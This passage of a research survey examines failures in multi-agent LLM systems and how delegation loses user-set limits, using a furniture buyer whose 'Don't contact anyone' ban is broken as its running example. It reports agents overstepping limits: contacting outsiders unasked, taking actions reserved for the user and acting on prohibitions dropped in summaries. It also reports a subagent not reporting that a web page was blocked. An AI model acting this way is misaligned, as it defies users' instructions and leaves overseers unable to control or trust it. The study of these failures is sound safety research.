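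For the furniture buyer, such a check would compare supplier B's form with the instruction "Don't contact anyone", even if the orchestrator had left those words out of the brief. But a language model also writes this central policy from the user's request. If the model takes "contact" to mean only emails and phone calls, the software will let every subagent submit the form.

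## How far the failure counts can be trusted

MAST's percentages, like most figures on failing agents, depend on a person or a language model reading a trace and naming what went wrong. In tests by several groups, models often blamed the wrong agent and usually picked the wrong step, and experts sometimes disagreed. Labels that cover only failed runs, even if accurate, can miss runs in which an agent exceeded the task's limits.

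### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. One system was Magentic-One. An algorithm designed the others, each a team of GPT-4o agents built for a single question. In each log, three experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

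$$(i^*, t^*) = \text{the earliest } (i, t) \text{ for which } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, $\tau$ is the run as it happened, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected. The label depends on how the corrected run would have ended. That run never took place, so the annotators had to judge the label from the log, for example by visiting the websites an agent had opened to see whether the missing fact was there. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion.

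Models did much worse. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would find the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, averaged over the same conditions. So GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent at fault, but barely better at finding the step. On the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

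When a task limit is lost, knowing which step failed matters as much as knowing which agent did. If a judge attributes the failure to the orchestrator, a developer still doesn't know whether the orchestrator misread the request, left the limit out of a brief or accepted a result without checking it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that totals are more reliable than single labels. In the Magentic-One logs, all three of their methods identified WebSurfer as the agent that made decisive errors most often, and so did the experts. But a judge that blamed WebSurfer every time would also pass this test. Individual mistakes cancel out in a total only if they don't consistently favour some labels over others. If a judge regularly blames a subagent for not following instructions when the instructions were bad, labelling more traces will make the total more precise without correcting that bias.

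### Finding every error in a trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to mark every error in 148 traces, whether or not it decided the outcome. They found 841, or nearly six per trace. Some traces came from a manager agent working with a search agent, and others from a single coding agent.

Models then had to name the type of each error and find its location. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 18% on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. These scores date from spring 2025. Length was part of the difficulty, because the coding traces didn't fit into the context of three of the eight models, including OpenAI's o3. Models that can read longer inputs would at least avoid that problem.

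The two error types that look relevant to limits can miss breaches of them. "Goal deviation" covers agents that get distracted and don't return to the task, but a subagent that submits supplier B's quote form is still pursuing its goal. "Resource abuse" covers repeated tool calls, but fifty subagents that each run a different search don't repeat a call. Resource abuse was also hard to label. Reviewers changed only about 5% of the steps they checked, but a third of their changes to the coding traces involved this type.

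Deshpande and colleagues included some real limits. To provoke errors, they told the coding agent to keep its printed output short. In one trace the limit was 500 characters, but the agent printed the contents of an entire code repository. The annotators classed this under "context handling failures", a category for agents that lose track of context or instructions. The taxonomy also has a category for not complying with instructions, so anyone counting broken limits would have to check both. Nearly all the models scored zero at detecting context handling failures, so they would be of little help.

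The annotators also rated each whole trace from 1 to 5 for "instruction adherence". The scale combines how closely the agent followed the user's guidelines with whether it completed the task, so an agent that completed the task by breaking a guideline has no obvious score.

### Two expert labels for one run

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure that a run doesn't recover from. Their 170 failed runs include 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, and they dispute the original label for one of those 44.

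A team of agents had to find and read a PDF. Zhang and colleagues blamed the failure on WebSurfer, which couldn't access the documents at step 3. Barke and colleagues point out that the Orchestrator recovered by giving the job to FileSurfer. They blame FileSurfer, which tried to open a file at a path that didn't exist at step 33. Both groups had experts read the same log to find the error that decided the outcome, but a developer would repair web browsing based on Zhang's label and file handling based on Barke's.

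Barke and colleagues also report newer scores, from their diagnostic system AgentRx. A language model first writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the log so far. For instance, if a shop's database returns a list of T-shirts and the agent tells the customer that 11 are available, one check recounts the list. A judge then reads the log together with any failed checks. With GPT-5, AgentRx identified the right agent in 71% of the 44 Magentic-One runs and the exact step in about 36%.

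AgentRx's accuracy in finding the failure step is well above the 2025 results, but the two aren't directly comparable because Barke and colleagues scored AgentRx against their own labels. GPT-5 alone, without the checks, found the step in 33% of the same runs, so most of the apparent progress comes from the newer model, the new labels or both. The checks helped more with customer-service agents, where they raised accuracy from 30% to 43%.

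### A wrong plan and a broken plan

AgentRx's taxonomy separates forming a wrong plan from failing to follow a right one. If the orchestrator takes the furniture buyer's five dollars as a ceiling on the price of a hinge, the label is "intent–plan misalignment". If the orchestrator understands the ban on contact and passes it on, but the subagent submits the form anyway, the label is "instruction/plan adherence failure", which explicitly includes unplanned extra actions. MAST's FM-1.1 would cover both. Three annotators applied AgentRx's categories consistently to 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89 between pairs.

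Adherence failures made up 18% to 33% of the critical failures in the four groups of runs, and misalignments made up 0% to 15%. These figures don't measure how often agents crossed limits, because adherence failures include skipped steps as well as unplanned actions, misalignments include mistakes about the goal, and each run gets only one critical label, for the failure that prevented success. A brief that leaves out a ban might instead count as "invention of new information", which also covers omitting relevant information without justification.

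One published annotation shows that an overstep can be given a harmless-sounding label. In a Magentic-One run with 22 marked failures, WebSurfer repeatedly fails to find information for a particular date, and the Orchestrator then tries to get it by email. The annotators marked at least eight such steps as misalignment because emailing was "not good strategy". Fourney and colleagues considered the same kind of behaviour, contacting outsiders unasked, the most worrying thing their agents did. A developer who read only the category would know that the plan was bad but wouldn't know that the agents had tried to contact an outsider.

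### When judges choose different types

Models also disagree about the type of failure, even when they don't have to find a step. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same final answers, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but differed widely on the type of failure.

One team of agents, asked for an Indian politician's country, apologised that its tools couldn't determine it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b labelled this an "empty prediction", and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact. The list of failure types also included "missing or underspecified output", which would fit at least as well. Because one answer can plausibly take three labels, the share of each failure type depends partly on which model does the judging.

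The failure count also depends on what the judge can see. In another case, a team repeatedly produced the correct answer but never finished. A judge with access to the running system would record a failure, while one that read only the text afterwards might record a success.

Labelling errors distort rare types the most. Suppose agents cross a limit in 20 of 1,000 runs. A judge catches 18 of these, or 90%, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 runs, which adds 49. It reports 67 crossed limits, more than three times the true number, and nearly three-quarters of its flags are false. If both of the judge's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered:

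$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

This correction requires the judge's two error rates, which can't be worked out from overall agreement alone. The judge in this example is right in 949 of 1,000 runs, slightly better than the 94% that Cemri and colleagues report for theirs across all 14 modes. Estimating the two error rates for a rare mode requires many human-labelled examples of it, probably far more than the 19 traces with published human labels in MAST contain.

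### Errors in runs that succeed

Even a correct label doesn't establish why a run failed. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) looked for "implicit failures", errors that agents correct, work around or carry forward without any single error deciding the outcome. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from MAST. At least one such error appeared in 75.2% of failed runs and 54.3% of successful ones. Finding an error in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

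The successful runs contained 225 of these errors. Agents repaired or worked around 97 of them, 77 were trivial, and the other 51 carried into later steps uncorrected.

The true failure counts are probably higher. Two people checked a sample, and both accepted 64 of the 73 errors that Gemini had marked. They also found 21 that it had missed, though they agreed on only five of those. People seem to find it easier to confirm an error that a model has marked than to agree on which errors it missed.

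Comparing failed and successful runs is better than studying failures alone. In the study of agent debates, for example, groups ignored corrections far more often in failed debates than in successful ones. This gap gives developers a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that ignoring corrections caused the failures. Hard questions may make agents more likely both to ignore corrections and to answer wrongly. Failed runs may also last longer, giving agents more chances to make any kind of error.

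Some labels are also tied to the outcome by definition. If a team checks and approves a wrong answer, the check was wrong too, so "incorrect verification" will be more common in failed runs whatever caused the original mistake. Step repetition isn't tied to the outcome in this way, but it could be either a cause or a symptom of failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied single agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They argue that repeated tool calls use up context that the agent needs for evidence. But an agent may also repeat its searches because it can't find the fault.

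Comparing runs of the same task can reduce these problems. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash found the right diagnosis in at least one run for 89% of scenarios, but in every run for only 51%. In the 38% of scenarios where it was right in some runs and wrong in others, task difficulty can't explain the difference.

### Replaying a run with the error corrected

An experiment can test causes more directly. Jha and colleagues changed only the order in which agents examined the evidence, so that it led from the symptoms to the underlying fault. The share of scenarios that agents got right in most runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model, although the agents saw no new evidence. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the order, so the order may have been a clue, but the result is still stronger evidence about causes than a count of labels.

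Huang and colleagues tested the errors themselves. They restored a run to the point just before an error and continued it in two ways, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of seven combinations of system and benchmark, they replayed 50 failed runs and 50 successful ones. The table shows how often the failed runs now succeeded:

| System and benchmark | Original step | Corrected step | Difference in points (95% interval) |
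|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | 46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| AG2, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | 41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | 27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| AG2, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | 23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| AG2, GSM-Plus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

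In the top four rows, correcting a single error often made the run succeed, so many of these supposedly implicit errors could be the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. In the other three rows, the corrections made no clear difference.

The middle columns also show how much outcomes depend on chance. When Huang and colleagues replayed failed GSM-Plus runs without changing anything, 42.1% succeeded. Only 36.7% of Magentic-One's successful runs succeeded again when replayed unchanged. If an annotator attributes one of those failures to an error in the trace, the same trace up to that point might have led to success in another run.

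The large gains may overstate the effect of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably stronger than the models that ran some of these teams, so its corrections might have contained part of the answer. To test this, researchers could use Gemini to rewrite steps without errors in failed runs and see whether those runs also succeed.

### Crossed limits in successful runs

Zhang and colleagues, Barke and colleagues, and the taxonomy of agent debates all included only failed runs. That makes sense for finding out why agents give wrong answers, but it produces a biased sample of crossed limits, because an agent can succeed by crossing a limit.

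Suppose a hundred teams attempt the buyer's price check. In 40 of them, a subagent submits supplier B's form despite the ban, and the team returns all three prices. In the other 60, the subagent obeys the ban and the team returns only two. A benchmark that asks for three prices counts the 40 as successes and the 60 as failures. A researcher who studies the failures will find no team that broke the ban, and a labeller might even mark the obedient teams down for stopping too early.

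Real measurements suggest that this bias can be large. In Xu and colleagues' office tasks, teams with three levels of supervisors finished all the required work in 98.6% of tasks and took an action reserved for the user in 19.8%. Since only 1.4% of tasks were left incomplete, the teams must have finished the work in at least 93% of the tasks where they took a reserved action. A study of only the failed tasks would have missed nearly all of these cases, just as the ten outcome checks in the Salesforce study missed a vendor's agent disclosing a confidential fact.

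A dataset that includes successful runs can still miss broken task limits if its labels aren't designed to record them. Huang and colleagues counted 183 successes among the 1,048 MAST traces they used, so MAST-Data includes successful runs. Their own taxonomy also covers successful runs, but its error types mostly describe steps that don't help with the task. Their example of an "unnecessary action" is WebSurfer dealing with a cookie notice when it already knew which page to open. The label records a wasted step, but not whether the agent accepted something on the user's behalf.

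The paper's recovery categories raise a similar problem. An agent that hits an obstacle and finds another route has made a "self-workaround", which counts as absorbing the error. If Magentic-One had managed to reset the password after its failed logins, that label would have fitted well, even though the account's owner might have preferred the reset to fail.

### What a count of crossed limits would need

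To count crossed limits, a dataset would have to keep four things for every run, whether it succeeded or not. In the price check, they might look like this:

| Record | Example | What a researcher can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit as the user stated it, with any later changes | "Don't contact anyone" | Whether there was a limit to cross |
| Every brief, as the subagent received it | "Find supplier B's price for the hinge" | Whether the orchestrator lost the limit or the subagent ignored it |
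| Every action, with its target and content | Submitted a form with the firm's name to supplier B | What the agent did, beyond what it reported |
| The authorisation for each action | None, or "buyer approved this form at 10:42" | Whether the action was a breach or had permission |

Ordinary logs already contain much of this information. TRAIL's traces use OpenTelemetry, a standard format for software logs in which each step has its own identifier. Authorisation is harder to record because users often give permission in conversation, and the log would have to link their words to a particular action.

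The dataset would also need to record which runs gave agents a reason to cross the limit. If supplier B publishes its price, the subagent has no reason to submit a form, so a run without a breach is little evidence of obedience. Ten breaches in 1,000 runs is a low rate if agents had a reason to cross the limit in every run, but a high one if they had a reason in only 20. The dataset should include blocked attempts too. A network block kept Magentic-One's agents from reaching the real Reddit, so the site was unaffected, but they had still tried to go there.

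Given these records, software could do part of the counting. Each check in AgentRx has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. For the buyer, the condition could be that a step sends information outside the firm, and the test could be whether the buyer had authorised it. Barke and colleagues found that failed checks sometimes mislead a judge, because a real violation late in a run may only be a consequence of the original error. This makes it harder to find causes but doesn't affect the count of breaches, which includes those caused by earlier mistakes.

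The records would also make it possible to estimate how much delegation contributes. If $p$ is the share of briefs in which the limit survives or is lost, and $b$ is how often subagents then cross it, the overall rate is:

$$\text{breach rate} = p_{\text{kept}} \times b_{\text{kept}} + p_{\text{lost}} \times b_{\text{lost}}$$

Suppose 70% of briefs include the limit, and 10% of the subagents that receive them cross it. The other 30% omit the limit, and half of the subagents that receive those cross it. The overall crossing rate is 7% plus 15%, or 22%. If every brief had included the limit, the rate might have been 10%, so incomplete briefs would account for 12 of the 22 points. This assumes the two groups of runs are otherwise alike, but orchestrators might drop limits more often on long tasks, where subagents also have more opportunities to overstep. Replaying the same runs with the missing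 limit restored to the brief, as Huang and colleagues did with corrected steps, would remove that doubt.

Breaches of unstated limits are harder to count, because the log contains no written limit to compare with the agents' actions. The buyer assumed that no agent would reveal how many hinges the firm buys in a year, but never wrote this down. Researchers could ask users before a run to list what they would object to, and not show the list to the agents. If they asked afterwards, a user who had just received three correct prices might decide that the form was acceptable.

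## Single agents and teams compared

The failure rate of a team of agents doesn't show how much failure delegation adds, because a single agent might fail just as often on the same tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, begin with failure rates of 41% to 87% for multi-agent systems "in production" and attribute most of these failures to coordination. But Cemri and colleagues measured these rates on benchmarks, and the rates include no results for a single agent working alone on the same tasks.

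Reid and colleagues distinguish existing risks that a team amplifies from failures that cannot occur in a single-agent system. A subagent that reads the furniture buyer's "Don't contact anyone" and submits supplier B's form anyway is an example of an existing risk, since an agent working alone could do the same. A brief that omits the ban is a new kind of failure, because an agent working alone doesn't need a brief. Starting fifty subagents for a simple question is also a new kind of failure, as is letting three subagents each spend the full five dollars. But delegation can also make existing kinds of failure less common, for example when an orchestrator catches a subagent's error, so it could increase or reduce failures overall.

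### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They used nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same tools and task prompts. One arrangement was a single agent. In another, several agents worked separately and software joined their outputs without comparing them. The other three added an orchestrator, rounds of debate between peers, or both.

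The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team. On Finance Agent, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
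| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The average change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results differed widely between tasks. The gain on Finance Agent is close to the 90.2% that Anthropic reports for its research system, and the work is similar. One subagent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. In a team, the orchestrator gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

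Kim and colleagues found that teams brought diminishing returns once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust result, but a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents scored below 45% on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, yet an orchestrator brought no real gain on either. The software and command-line results are imprecise because each combination ran only 20 tasks, so any one score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

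It's hard to tell how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues write that they matched single agents and teams on total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per run, and on the maximum number of steps, so each team member got fewer steps than an agent working alone. Teams still took 58% to 515% more turns. These statements are compatible if the teams' turns were shorter. But the paper also reports success per 1,000 tokens as 67.7 for one agent and 21.5 for a team with an orchestrator. Since both succeeded at about 46% of tasks on average, these figures can both be right only if the team used about three times as many tokens.

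If the teams used more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are more striking, and the extra tokens may explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The same paper reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator. These factors cannot be ratios of task failure rates, though they are easy to misread that way. A single agent failed at about 54% of the tasks in these benchmarks, so even a team that failed at every task would fail less than twice as often.

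Kim and colleagues define two different measures. The task-level factor compares failure rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks one agent fails}}$$

They put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Averaging the six benchmarks above gives about 1.14 for separate agents and 1.03 with an orchestrator. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level measures of how much extra work coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the logs. The trace-level factor didn't significantly predict success by itself in the paper's statistical model, which also included measures such as efficiency and overhead.

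*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites 17.2 and 4.4 next to a theorem about the ratio of failure probabilities. Under the theorem, $n$ independent agents can multiply the probability of failure by at most $n$. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in their main experiments, so a factor of 17.2 would exceed the limit if it measured that ratio.

Their breakdown by type of error is more useful for separating old failures from new ones:

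| Type of error | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Small numerical errors build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| An agent omits information established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Agents misread messages or conflict over tasks | Not applicable | 0% | 1.8% |

With an orchestrator, the three old types became rarer and one new type appeared. Letting peer agents also message each other raised the new type to 12.4%.

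The omissions in the third row are the closest to a forgotten limit. An orchestrator cut them by roughly half or more, apparently because it combined the agents' findings at the end, so not every handoff loses information. But the missing facts were ones that an agent needed for its next step in reasoning. An orchestrator that checks whether the three hinge prices make sense would notice a missing price, while it has no similar reason to notice a missing ban.

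### Five attempts and a vote

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with a simple alternative in which one model answers each question five times, reasoning step by step, and the most common answer is taken as final. The teams came from six systems that automatically choose which agents to use and how to connect them.

The researchers reported costs but didn't equalise them. The table shows the results with GPT-5. For each benchmark, it uses the best of the six automatic systems, chosen after seeing the scores, which favours the teams. SMFR is a set of 588 share-price problems that the researchers wrote to suit teamwork.

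| Benchmark | Five attempts and a vote | Best automatic team | Cost of the vote | Cost of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.4% | 87.0% | $46 | $39 |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9% | 38.2% | $116 | $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1% | 56.0% | $286 | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% | 81.6% | $67 | $126 |
| SMFR (share prices) | 57.0% | 63.0% | $478 | $910 |

The results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The best team scored about the same as the vote on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Lite and cost slightly less. It scored higher on HLE-Maths and SMFR but cost much more, so the extra spending could explain the gain. The case against teams is stronger for the weaker systems. MAS-Zero, for example, scored 71.6% on BrowseComp-Plus and cost $1,370.

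Many of these teams barely delegated anything. In the DyLAN system, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. In a separate test on science questions, apparently with GPT-4o, teams whose agents all had the role of "assistant" scored slightly higher than teams of experts (54.4% against 53.4%). Another system, AFlow, designed 14 teams, half of which ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. Comparisons with such teams can show whether extra attempts are worth the money, but they don't test what happens to a task limit when an orchestrator writes a brief.

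Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed a team by hand for the share-price problems. One agent extracts the structure of the problem, a second finds the relevant prices, and a third calculates. An ordinary program passes the work between them and makes the final comparison. With GPT-5 this team scored 96.5%, against 57.0% for the vote, at a similar cost. With GPT-4o the team scored 22.6% and the vote 22.1%.

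This is the best result for teams in the study, but delegation may not be the only cause. People worked out how to divide the problem, and the program did some of the reasoning. A fairer control would give one GPT-5 agent the same division and program. The design does help preserve task limits, because a program that copies "Don't contact anyone" from one stage to the next will copy it every time.

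Researchers disagree about whether the vote is a single-agent or a multi-agent method. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a shared collection of code for testing multi-agent systems, classes it as multi-agent. With the model Llama-3.3-70B, a single answer scored 58.9% on average across ten benchmarks, the vote scored 61.6%, and a debate between agents scored 62.4%. Of these three, the best multi-agent method therefore leads the best single-agent method by 3.5 points if the vote counts as multi-agent, but by only 0.8 points if it counts as single-agent.

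The comparison also depends on how researchers score errors. In the same study, one team's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 79.0% when a language model marked the answers, but 25.6% when a text-comparison rule marked the same answers. The language model agreed with people more than 98% of the time and the best text rule only 65%, so most of the apparent errors were probably differences in format.

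Voting also works better for questions than for actions. If five attempts at the price check each submit supplier B's form, a vote can choose the best answer, but the supplier will already have received five enquiries.

### Forecasts with the same information

A team may do better because its agents see more documents or use more tools, not because they divide the work well. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to rule out the first explanation by testing five ways of coordinating Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, prompt template and maximum length for each reply. They used 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the events were settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web.

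Total computing wasn't equal across arrangements. The paper's introduction lists a constant token budget per question, but the abstract describes a fixed limit on each call. The total could vary and was counted as a cost, so an arrangement with more calls could use more tokens.

An "error" here is a matter of degree. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an agent gives a 70% chance to an event that happens, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. A standard formula then splits the average:

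$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Calibration error is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events. Two teams can have the same total score for different reasons, and a success rate alone would not show the difference.

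Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted a pattern for each of the five arrangements, and three of the predictions held. Two arrangements gave the best accuracy for their cost. However, no difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several pairs, so 100 questions were too few to rank them.

Holding information constant makes sense in a study of forecasting, but not in a study of task limits. A brief that omits the buyer's ban harms the team because it gives the subagent less information. If researchers gave every agent the same text, they would remove the failure they wanted to measure.

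### The same limit with and without delegation

Xu and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they gave the same office tasks and reserved actions to one agent and to teams. Delegation through three levels of agents raised the share of tasks with a reserved action from 0.4% to 19.8%.

These teams also completed more of the required work, so some of the breaches might come from getting further. But the single agent left 14.9% of tasks unfinished, so tasks that only the team completed could account for at most 14.9 of the 19.4 points.

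Xu and colleagues' results with safeguards show that limits are often lost after the user has stated them. In the two settings where GPT-5.6 Sol led the team, the judge found that limits were lost in more than 44% of cases. Checking each action against the user's original request reduced this rate to about 1%. The handoffs were the same, but the software could recover the limit from the request. The check didn't change the rate for Gemini.

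Most of the reserved actions that got past this check did so because the test software automatically approved every confirmation request. When Xu and colleagues replayed the logs with every confirmation refused, completion fell by at most 1.1 points in five configurations and by 5.8 points with Sol, even though the agents had no chance to replan after a refusal.

The single agent's 0.4% does not hold in every setting. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, the worst model obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation but only 20% at the twenty-fifth, without any delegation. It still followed 100% of instructions to include something. A new subagent with a short context might do better if its brief contains the prohibition.

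An agent can also lose a limit without a handoff, when its own history is summarized. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes agents whose software summarizes their history to save space. The summary keeps the goal but drops the prohibition, and the agent then does what was prohibited. Its status messages still sound confident and don't show that anything is missing. But losing the limit doesn't always lead to a breach. In one moderation task with weakened constraints, the model hy4-preview asked the policy lead before suspending five accounts, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended them immediately.

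Delegation can also hide a restriction that an agent discovers while working. In one trace from *Lost in Delegation*, a subagent can't open a web page because the site bars automated visitors. It doesn't report this, and the orchestrator keeps sending requests that fail for the same reason. An agent working alone would at least have had the refusal in its context.

### Three handoffs at 95%

A simple calculation shows why long chains cause concern. If each handoff keeps a limit with probability $p$, and the handoffs are independent, the chance that the limit survives $n$ of them is:

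$$P(\text{limit survives}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$ and three handoffs, this is $0.95^3$, or about 0.86. About one chain in seven therefore loses the limit, even though each handoff seems reliable by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a 3% loss at each step, which compounds to about 14% over five steps and 26% over ten.

The assumption of independence can be wrong in a way that helps the team. Suppose that after every handoff a checker compares the brief with the buyer's request and restores a missing limit 80% of the time. The chance that the limit is present after three handoffs rises from 0.86 to about 0.99, and stays near that level however long the chain is. The checker needs the original request, because the previous brief won't contain words that were dropped two steps earlier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly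 recommends that at least one agent in a chain verify against an independent source.

Independence can also fail because agents share a mistake. If the orchestrator reads "Keep it under five dollars" as a limit on the price of a hinge, none of its three subagents will have a budget for the run. If each brief independently had a 5% chance of omitting the budget, all three would omit it about once in 8,000 runs. If the 5% comes from a single misreading by the orchestrator, all three omit it once in 20 runs. The shared reading also makes it more likely that all three briefs are right, so the average omission rate per brief is the same in both cases.

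Copies of one model may also drop the same phrase. If the first agent rewrites a vague limit clearly, later agents may be more likely to keep it. In either case, the probability of keeping the limit differs from one handoff to the next.

Xu and colleagues' results don't fit a constant $p$ well. If every level avoided a breach 97.3% of the time, as the first did, the breach rates would be 5.3% with two levels and 7.9% with three. The actual rates were 11.7% and 19.8%. These rates count breaches, not lost limits, so they don't measure $p$ directly, and agents at different levels may have had different work. Still, a developer who tested only one level and extrapolated would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

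### An experiment that would separate the causes

Xu and colleagues have shown that delegation can increase breaches. Their comparison doesn't establish how much of the increase comes from missing words, how much from agents that ignore a limit they received, and what happens to limits on amounts. An experiment could separate these by giving one set of tasks, with the same model and tools, to several arrangements:

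| Arrangement | What the acting agent receives | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The user's full request | How often the model breaks a limit it has |
| One agent after a summary | A summary by the same model | How much compression adds without delegation |
| Orchestrator and subagents | A brief by the orchestrator | How much delegation adds |
| The same team with the request attached | The brief and the user's exact words | How much of that comes from missing words |
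| Chains of two, three and five handoffs | The last brief in the chain | Whether the loss at each handoff is constant |

All the arrangements would need the same total token budget, including the tokens the orchestrator uses to write briefs and read reports. Researchers should also repeat the test with larger budgets, since a team might avoid a breach only because it ran out of tokens before it could commit one.

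Every task would need to give the agent a reason to cross the limit, as supplier B's form does. Each would also need a matching version without the limit, because an agent that never submits the form, even when allowed to, hasn't shown that it respects the ban. For each run, the researchers would record whether the limit reached the acting agent, whether that agent attempted a forbidden action, and whether the team finished the permitted work.

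Limits on amounts need a separate measure. For a five-dollar budget, the researchers would add up the whole team's spending. They could give the orchestrator a running total in half the runs, to see whether the team overspends because the orchestrator lacks this information or because it ignores it.

The experiment would have to be large, because breaches may be rare. Researchers would need about 1,500 independent runs of each arrangement to distinguish a breach rate of 3% from one of 5%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer who sees no breach in 100 runs can't rule out a true rate of 3%.
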